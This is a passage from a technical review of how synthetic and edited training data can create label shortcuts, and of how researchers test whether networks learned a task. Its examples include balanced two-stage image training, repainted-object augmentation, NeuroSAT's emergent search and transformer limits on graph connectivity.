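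| Background and source | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Land, real | 95 | 5 |
| Land, synthetic | 0 | 90 |
| Water, real | 5 | 95 |
| Water, synthetic | 90 | 0 |

Each background now has 95 birds of each kind, and the real and synthetic images each include equal numbers of the two kinds. But predicting the bird that usually appears on the background in real images, and the other bird in synthetic ones, still gives the correct label for 370 of the 380 images. A network can learn this rule if it can detect traces of the image generator.

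Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that no amount of added synthetic data removes this dependence entirely, because the real images are still in the training set and among them the background predicts the bird as well as before. Discarding real images could restore the balance, but would leave less data to train on.

Their remedy is to train the network in two stages, first on a balanced set of synthetic images, with equal numbers in every group, and then on the real images. Within each stage all the images have the same source, so the network cannot use the source to predict the label. The table compares this with two ways of mixing the sources, using equal numbers of synthetic images, on a dataset of dogs and birds with misleading backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the combination of class and background where it does worst.

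| Method | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Add synthetic images to the rare groups | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Add a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Balanced synthetic set first, real images afterwards | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Pretraining on synthetic images and then training on real ones gave higher worst-group accuracy than synthetic images alone (51.2%), real images alone (30.6%) or the reverse order (59.6%). The synthetic set must also be balanced. On photographs of faces in which gender predicted smiling, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% after pretraining on balanced synthetic images and 69.6% after pretraining on synthetic images with the same bias as the real data.

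The real images in the second stage are still biased, so the network can relearn the shortcut. Sampling rare groups more often in that stage, or giving more weight to the group with the worst results, added about 3 points on average across three datasets.

### Repainting the object and keeping the background

*DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) replaces only part of each image. The program finds the bird in a photograph, erases it and uses a diffusion model to paint a bird of the other class in its place. The background stays the same, so a landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in a forest. The program then uses a classifier trained on the original data to discard images in which the change seems to have failed, and retrains that classifier on the real and remaining repainted images.

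| Dataset | Original classifier, worst group | Without discarding | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 74.6% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| Hair colour and gender | 42.2% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| Cats, dogs and furniture | 67.0% | 80.6% | 81.2% |

Repainting often fails. The program discarded 299 of its 400 attempts to turn a dog into a cat, often because the dog was tiny or missing from the photograph. Keeping all the failures lowered performance by only 0.6 to 4.1 points, which is consistent with the finding in *COCO-Counterfactuals* that moderate label error is tolerable.

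The improvement over the original classifier is large, but simpler methods achieve much of it. Retraining only a network's last layer on a small balanced set of real images gives 92.9% on the birds and 88.3% on hair colour. That method needs group labels for the balanced set, though Yazdan Parast and colleagues also use group labels to tune their method. Their method leads most clearly on cats and dogs, where the next best method in their comparison reached 78.3%.

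### How many synthetic examples to add

When one class is rare, engineers commonly generate examples of that class until both have equal numbers. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, analyse when this helps. Let π₀ be the majority class's share of the training data and π̃ the share of synthetic examples. The leading part of the error depends on the size of the vector

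b = (π₀ − 1/2) · u + π̃ · v.

Here u measures how differently the two classes move the network's weights near the best solution for balanced data, and v measures how differently synthetic and real examples of the rare class move them. Adding synthetic examples reduces the first term and increases the second.

If u is zero, imbalance was not the problem, and imperfect synthetic examples can only do harm. If u is not zero, they can help, but making the classes equal in size may not be best. In one example, the majority class is centred at 0, the rare class at 1, and a poor generator's examples around 0.5. With 1,000 majority and 100 rare examples, equal class sizes would require 900 synthetic examples, but the two terms cancel at 3,600. If v points in a different direction from u, no number of synthetic examples makes the two terms cancel.

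Engineers cannot observe u and v directly, so Ma and Zhang recommend trying several amounts of synthetic data and keeping the one with the lowest loss on real validation data, with both classes weighted equally. In simulations where u was zero, this procedure usually chose few or no synthetic examples. However, validation requires setting aside real examples of the rare class, which are already scarce. The theory assumes a small, fixed number of input features, so it is only a rough guide for large image networks.

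### Sending both classes through the same generator

If only one class is generated, every synthetic example belongs to that class, so a classifier can use signs of generation to predict the label. To avoid this, both classes must pass through the same generator in equal numbers. The two-stage image method meets this requirement, unlike generating extra examples only for a rare class.

Data can follow this rule and still contain a shortcut. In the bird table, both classes have 90 synthetic images, but background and source together still reveal the label. The edited reviews have the same problem. If 70% of the original reviews of romantic films are positive, then 70% of their edited versions are negative, so "romantic" and "edited" predict the label only in combination. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so the "edited" cue was partly available. The reversed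 link between genre and label also helps explain why the LSTM trained only on edited reviews scored just 62.5% on originals.

A network may not use a cue even when it is available. The repainted birds also contain an editing cue, since every successfully repainted bird on land is a waterbird and signs of repainting could therefore reveal the label. A network that relied on this cue would misclassify real waterbirds on land, but the retrained classifier was right on at least 93% of every group of real test images. Kaushik and colleagues' gains on Amazon reviews and tweets also suggest that their networks did not depend mainly on detecting edits.

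The generator would close this gap by making a version of each seed for every label, including the one it already has. For each review, an editor would write one version with the verdict reversed and one reworded version with the same verdict. The image program would replace a landbird once with a waterbird and once with another landbird. Among the generated examples, the topic or background would then carry no information about the label, and training on them before the originals would keep the two sources separate. Neither Kaushik and colleagues nor Yazdan Parast and colleagues tried this. The closest evidence is the 13-point advantage of balanced over biased pretraining on faces.

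Even the stricter rule does not remove cues that writers add because they know the label. GPT-4 wrote the examples for all three labels and still began its entailments with "There", and human editors inserted "not" to make contradictions. An engineer can find such cues only by examining the output, for example with a hypothesis-only classifier.

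## Testing whether a network learned the task

A hypothesis-only classifier can show that a dataset leaks its labels, but not whether a network trained on that dataset used the leak. Tests of the network itself vary widely in how convincing they are. The weakest rule out one kind of shortcut, while the strongest extract an answer that anyone can verify, such as an assignment that satisfies a formula.

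### Baselines that see only part of each example

Partial-input baselines for language inference go back to 2018, when Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. tested classifiers that were given only the hypotheses, not the premises. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) reports that the simple text classifier Gururangan et al. used reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, and 53.9% on MNLI, a similar dataset with text from several genres.

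A baseline's score is only a lower bound on the leak. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 71.9%, five points more than a weaker baseline scored on the same data. A baseline that scores at chance may also be too weak to find a cue. The LSTM that Selsam and colleagues tried stayed at 50% on formula pairs that their message-passing network, NeuroSAT, learned to classify with 85% accuracy.

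Even a perfect partial-input baseline would miss shortcuts that need the whole example. For instance, a classifier that sees only one sentence of a pair cannot use the word overlap between the two. Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 MNLI examples per label and tested it on HANS, where all the pairs have high overlap. The model correctly classified 98.7% of the pairs with entailment and 7.4% of those without.

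Kavumba and colleagues also looked for both kinds of cue in one network. They used COPA, a set of questions that describe a situation and ask which of two options is its more likely cause or effect. Earlier researchers had set apart the questions that networks could answer after seeing only the options. Kavumba and colleagues also set apart those that networks could answer after seeing the full question with the words of each option shuffled. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on eight examples.

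| Baseline used to split the questions | Questions the baseline can answer | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Options alone | 79.1% | 77.4% |
| Whole question, options shuffled | 83.0% | 55.7% |

The first row suggests that the network used no shortcut, but the second suggests it did. However, shuffled words keep much of their meaning, so a person could often still pick the more likely option. The questions behind the 55.7% may therefore just be harder.

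A word-count baseline uses all the symbols in an example but not their order. It can detect some cues that depend on both parts of an example. For instance, a word-count network reached 57.1% on the four-formula groups of Evans and colleagues. But it misses cues in how the symbols are arranged, such as a contradiction that always has the same form.

### A second generator and every small case

Testing a network on data from a second generator for the same task shows whether it relies on cues that hold only in the first generator's data. For example, BERT's accuracy on the deepest SimpleLogic problems fell from 95.5% to 57.3% when the sampler changed.

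Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on a task with a simple exact solution. Given a graph (a set of points, some joined by links), the transformer must decide for every pair of points whether a path connects them. The training graphs were random, with 20 points and a 0.08 probability of a link between any two. They counted a graph as solved only if the transformer was right about every pair.

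The transformers solved almost all new random graphs, but almost none that consisted of two separate chains of ten points or two separate groups of ten points with every point linked to all the others in its group. Adding layers and trying many training settings did not help.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a rule based on the number of links at each point. In a random graph, points with many links usually belong to the same large connected piece, so a transformer can predict that two such points are connected without finding a path. In the fully linked groups, every point has nine links, so this rule would wrongly predict that points in different groups are connected. In the chains, no point has more than two links, so the rule would miss real connections.

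Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because data from both generators can contain the same shortcut feature. In both SimpleLogic samplers, for instance, a positive label becomes more likely as the number of rules grows.

Testing every example up to some size removes any doubt about sampling at that size. Take formulas with five variables and two literals per clause. There are ten pairs of variables and four ways to negate each pair, which gives 40 possible clauses and

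(40 choose 10) ≈ 848 million

formulas with ten different clauses. A program can test a small network on all of them. NeuroSAT's design guarantees the same answer after variables are renamed or their signs are swapped, so it needs only one test for each family of up to 5! · 2⁵ = 3,840 equivalent formulas. That leaves a few hundred thousand.

Small cases are often easy. In the exhaustive query containment test, always answering "no" would have been right more than 90% of the time. A network can also get every small case right by memorising the answers, or by using a method that fails at the next size up.

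### Pairs that differ in one edit

A stricter test than accuracy on minimally edited pairs is the share of pairs in which the network labels both members correctly. Each NeuroSAT training pair has one satisfiable formula and one unsatisfiable formula, which differ only in the sign of one literal. A rule that ignores signs gives both formulas the same answer, so its accuracy is 50% but its pair score is zero. On a test set of complete pairs, NeuroSAT correctly labels 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones, so it gets both right in at least 0.96 + 0.73 − 1 = 69% of pairs.

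Li and colleagues found that these pairs are also hard for other networks. Their benchmark, G4SATBench, has seven kinds of formula, with two sizes of each for training. NeuroSAT's lowest score was 78.0%, on pairs with 40 to 200 variables, compared with over 99% on three other kinds of formula. Networks trained on the pairs also did best on other kinds of formula, while most networks trained on a different kind did poorly on kinds they hadn't been trained on.

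A network can still get a high pair score by using a shortcut if the edits always fall in the same place, as they did in Selsam and colleagues' planted contradictions.

### What NeuroSAT learned

NeuroSAT learned only from yes-or-no labels for formulas with 10 to 40 variables. After 26 rounds of messages between clauses and literals, each literal produced a numerical vote, and the average vote determined the predicted label.

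For several rounds, nearly all the votes weakly favour "unsatisfiable". If the network ends up labelling the formula satisfiable, the votes then swing strongly to "satisfiable" within a few rounds and stop changing. At the same point, the lists of numbers that represent the literals separate into two clusters.

Selsam and colleagues read out assignments from the clusters by setting the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, then trying the reverse. This produced a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable test formulas with 40 variables.

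This is strong evidence that the network searches for solutions. The training data contained no assignments, and the clustering step uses no information about the clauses, so it could not have found the solutions. Luck is also implausible. Forty variables have about 10¹² possible assignments, and *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* reports a median of seven solutions per formula in a similar dataset. With seven solutions, two random tries would succeed for about one formula in 80 billion.

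The decoded assignments can also account for the network's accuracy on these formulas without any additional shortcut. A program that answered "satisfiable" when the decoded assignment satisfied the formula, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise, would be right on every unsatisfiable formula and 70% of the satisfiable ones. Its overall accuracy would be 85%, the same as NeuroSAT's.

Another test is whether a network solves more large formulas when it runs for more rounds. NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in the 26 rounds used in training, and 25% in about four times as many rounds. A search that needs more time on harder problems would show this improvement, but there would be no reason to expect it from a network that only estimated the label from surface statistics.

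Selsam and colleagues also tested NeuroSAT on graph problems translated into formulas. They drew small graphs, with about ten points and 17 links, from six random distributions. The task was to find colourings, groups of mutually linked points, and two kinds of covering set. NeuroSAT solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable problems after 512 rounds, although these problems had over two and a half times as many clauses as its 40-variable test formulas.

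They also ran survey propagation, a classical message-passing method, which solved none of the graph problems. They took this as a sign that NeuroSAT had found a different algorithm. But the comparison makes NeuroSAT look better than it is, because survey propagation suits large random formulas. Skenderi and colleagues note that the method has trouble converging on small ones, where short loops are common. A simple local search would have been a better comparison.

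NeuroSAT cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable. It never assigns high confidence to that answer, and however long it runs, it keeps changing its candidate solution without searching systematically enough to rule out the others. When it outputs "unsatisfiable", it has only failed to find a solution so far. A network like this would give that answer for almost every formula too large for it to handle, so it would appear highly accurate on unsatisfiable formulas.

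The same architecture produced evidence of unsatisfiability when Selsam and colleagues trained it on formulas with planted contradictions. In 98% of the test formulas, the literals involved in the contradiction formed their own cluster. A checkable answer proves that the network is right about one formula, but showing that the method is general would require more varied formulas than these.

### Networks as approximate optimisers

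Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, propose that NeuroSAT turns the yes-or-no question into an optimisation problem, that of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Classical methods for this problem represent each variable i by a vector vᵢ of length 1 and "true" by a fixed vector t. One way to penalise a clause is to multiply, over its literals, the terms

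(1 − sᵢ vᵢ · t) / 2,

where sᵢ is 1 for a plain literal and −1 for a negated one. If every vector equals t or −t, the product is 1 when all the literals are false and 0 otherwise, so the total penalty counts the unsatisfied clauses. Allowing vectors in between lets a program lower the penalty gradually and then round each vector to true or false.

Hůla and colleagues give several reasons to think that NeuroSAT does something similar. When they removed the votes and classified formulas only by how clearly the literals formed two clusters, accuracy stayed at 85%. On formulas with two literals per clause, a classical measure of this kind improved over the rounds. Random restarts, which often help in optimisation, raised the share of satisfiable 40-variable formulas solved from 80% with one start to 89.1% with 32. The share reached 94% when they used 16 starts, fixed the variables that were already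 close to true or false, and ran the network again on the simplified formula.

These similarities don't establish exactly what the network computes, and Hůla and colleagues leave that question open. When they trained a network directly on the penalty above, it classified only about 73% of formulas correctly, so training on yes-or-no answers seems to have produced a more effective method.

Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by decoding an assignment after every round. The number of unsatisfied clauses falls quickly at first, and then the assignment nearly stops changing, sometimes before it satisfies every clause. This resembles greedy local search, except that the network changes many variables at once. They saw this pattern both in networks trained to find assignments and in a NeuroSAT model trained only on labels.

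However, search may not explain all of the accuracy on other datasets. Li and colleagues trained some copies of NeuroSAT to classify formulas and others to find satisfying assignments. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the accuracy of answering "satisfiable" only when the second kind of network finds a satisfying assignment.

| Formulas | Classifier's accuracy | Satisfiable formulas solved | Accuracy from solutions alone |
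|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs, 10–40 variables | 96.0% | 88.5% | 94.2% |
| Edited pairs, 40–200 variables | 78.0% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| Random 3-SAT, 40–200 variables | 84.9% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| Industrial style, medium size | 99.6% | 70.8% | 85.4% |

In the last three rows, the classifiers did much better than the solutions alone would allow. They may search better than the networks trained to find assignments, but *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* found a smaller gap within a single network. Its NeuroSAT-style classifier was right on 83.9% of 40-variable formulas from edited pairs, while its decoded solutions accounted for 79.6%. The other 4.3 points could come from recognising that an assignment is close to a solution, or from surface features such as literal imbalance, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

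*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* also measured how well search works on formulas larger than those in training. It trained networks to output assignments and gave them up to 100 rounds on each formula. The table shows the share of satisfiable formulas they solved.

| Variables in test formulas | Trained on up to 40 variables | Trained on up to 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 81.2% |
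| 100 | 48.3% | 58.7% |
| 200 | 17.0% | 68.2% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 36.5% |

Training on larger formulas clearly extended the range, although it is unclear why the second network did better at 200 variables than at 100. The paper counts every unsolved formula as "unsatisfiable", so a network that solved nothing would score 50%. The first network's overall accuracy of 51.5% at 400 variables is therefore almost uninformative.

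In 2026, Skenderi and colleagues compared such networks with classical search on random formulas of up to 256 variables. A NeuroSAT network trained to find assignments solved 84.5% of the satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause, but only 47.5% of those with four. The best classical method solved 99.98% of the three-literal formulas and 95.2% of the four-literal ones. NeuroSAT's architecture can therefore learn a real search method, but one much weaker than the best classical method.

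### What failure on a second distribution proves

Zhang and colleagues concluded from the SimpleLogic results that BERT had not learned to reason. The results show that BERT did not learn a procedure that is correct on every problem, but they don't show that it learned only a shortcut. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation, so even a sound procedure would fail on problems that need more computation than the network can do.

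In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether formulas with ten clauses, two literals per clause and up to five variables are satisfiable, and then worked out what its parts compute. The first layers group the symbols into clauses. The later ones evaluate the formula under different assignments, of which there are at most 2⁵ = 32. The researchers tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the steps they had described and checking whether the output stayed the same. Evaluating assignments this way would be impractical with 50 variables, but it is a real method for deciding satisfiability rather than a shortcut.

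Ye and colleagues worked out the exact limit for connectivity. Their proof uses a simplified transformer and a table A, which has a 1 wherever two points are the same or share a link. The nonzero entries of Aᵏ show which points are at most k steps apart. Each layer can multiply three of the tables it already has, so the reach grows from 1 step to 3, then 9, and to 3ᴸ after L layers. They prove that some choice of weights solves every graph whose connected points are at most 3ᴸ steps apart, but that no choice of nonnegative weights solves every graph with distances of 3ᴸ + 1. In trained networks with two and three layers, accuracy was reliably above 99% only for connected points up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively.

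The limit on path length cannot explain the failures on chains and fully linked groups. The ends of a ten-point chain are nine steps apart, which two layers can handle, and every connected pair in a fully linked group is one step apart. A network limited only by path length would have solved both, so the failures suggest that the network learned a shortcut.

The training data determined which method the network learned. When two points are connected but too far apart for the network to find the path, training still rewards it for answering "connected", which it can do by counting links. Ye and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, training on many such graphs strengthens the counting rule, while training on graphs whose connected points are all close enough for the network to find the paths suppresses it. When they trained only on the second kind of graph, both simplified and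 ordinary transformers learned to find paths. Training examples that require more than the network can compute can therefore encourage a shortcut.

The clearest way to tell whether a network learned a limited procedure or a shortcut is to change the generator without making the problems larger or longer. A limited procedure should keep working, while a shortcut should fail even on easy problems. The SimpleLogic network trained on label-first data failed this test on proofs of only two steps. A researcher can also keep the same generator and increase the number of steps. A limited procedure should then fail at a predictable point, and adding rounds or layers should move that point, as extra rounds did for NeuroSAT.

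A third possibility is that the network computes something useful but maps it to the wrong label. For example, the language model that Juran and colleagues trained only on deep proofs answered "neutral" too often.

### Models that write out their reasoning or call a solver

A network that writes out its reasoning can use more steps on harder problems, so its number of layers no longer limits how long its computation can be. Evaluators can check the written steps as well as the label.

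*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* trained small transformers to write out a solver's search, which guesses a variable's value, deduces what follows and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Each training set had 500,000 formulas from one of three generators, all with 6 to 10 variables or all with 11 to 15. When tested on formulas in the same size range, the networks gave the right label at least 99% of the time for every combination of training and test generator.

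A program also checked every written step, and this test was harder to pass. In the worst case, 99.8% of the labels were right but only 86.1% of the written searches were valid throughout, so about one answer in seven was right despite a faulty step. A valid written search can justify either label, unlike NeuroSAT's clusters, because it either ends with a satisfying assignment or shows that every branch leads to a contradiction.

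Accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than in training. Some of these errors may come from the network running out of space before it answers, which the paper also counts as a wrong answer. Checking where each written search first goes wrong would distinguish these cases from faulty reasoning.

The same check is useful for current language models. A model that was never trained on a generator's output has not learned cues specific to that generator, so GPT-5's perfect score on SimpleLogic-style problems is easier to interpret than BERT's scores. But a model can learn those cues if developers train it on generated problems and reward only the right final label. Rewarding the model only for a valid assignment or proof removes most of the benefit of a shortcut, since a cue that predicts "satisfiable" does not supply the assignment.

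When a model calls a solver, the model's task is to translate the problem into a formula. The solver's answer is exact for that formula, but the formula may not match the problem. If there are only two possible labels, a wrong formula can still produce the right label. A better test than checking the label is to compare the model's formula with a correct translation that uses the same symbols, using a second solver call to check whether each entails the other. Rewording the problem, or changing one word that reverses the answer, shows whether the translation depends on familiar phrasing. Finding out whether the model can decide satisfiability by itself requires testing it without the solver.
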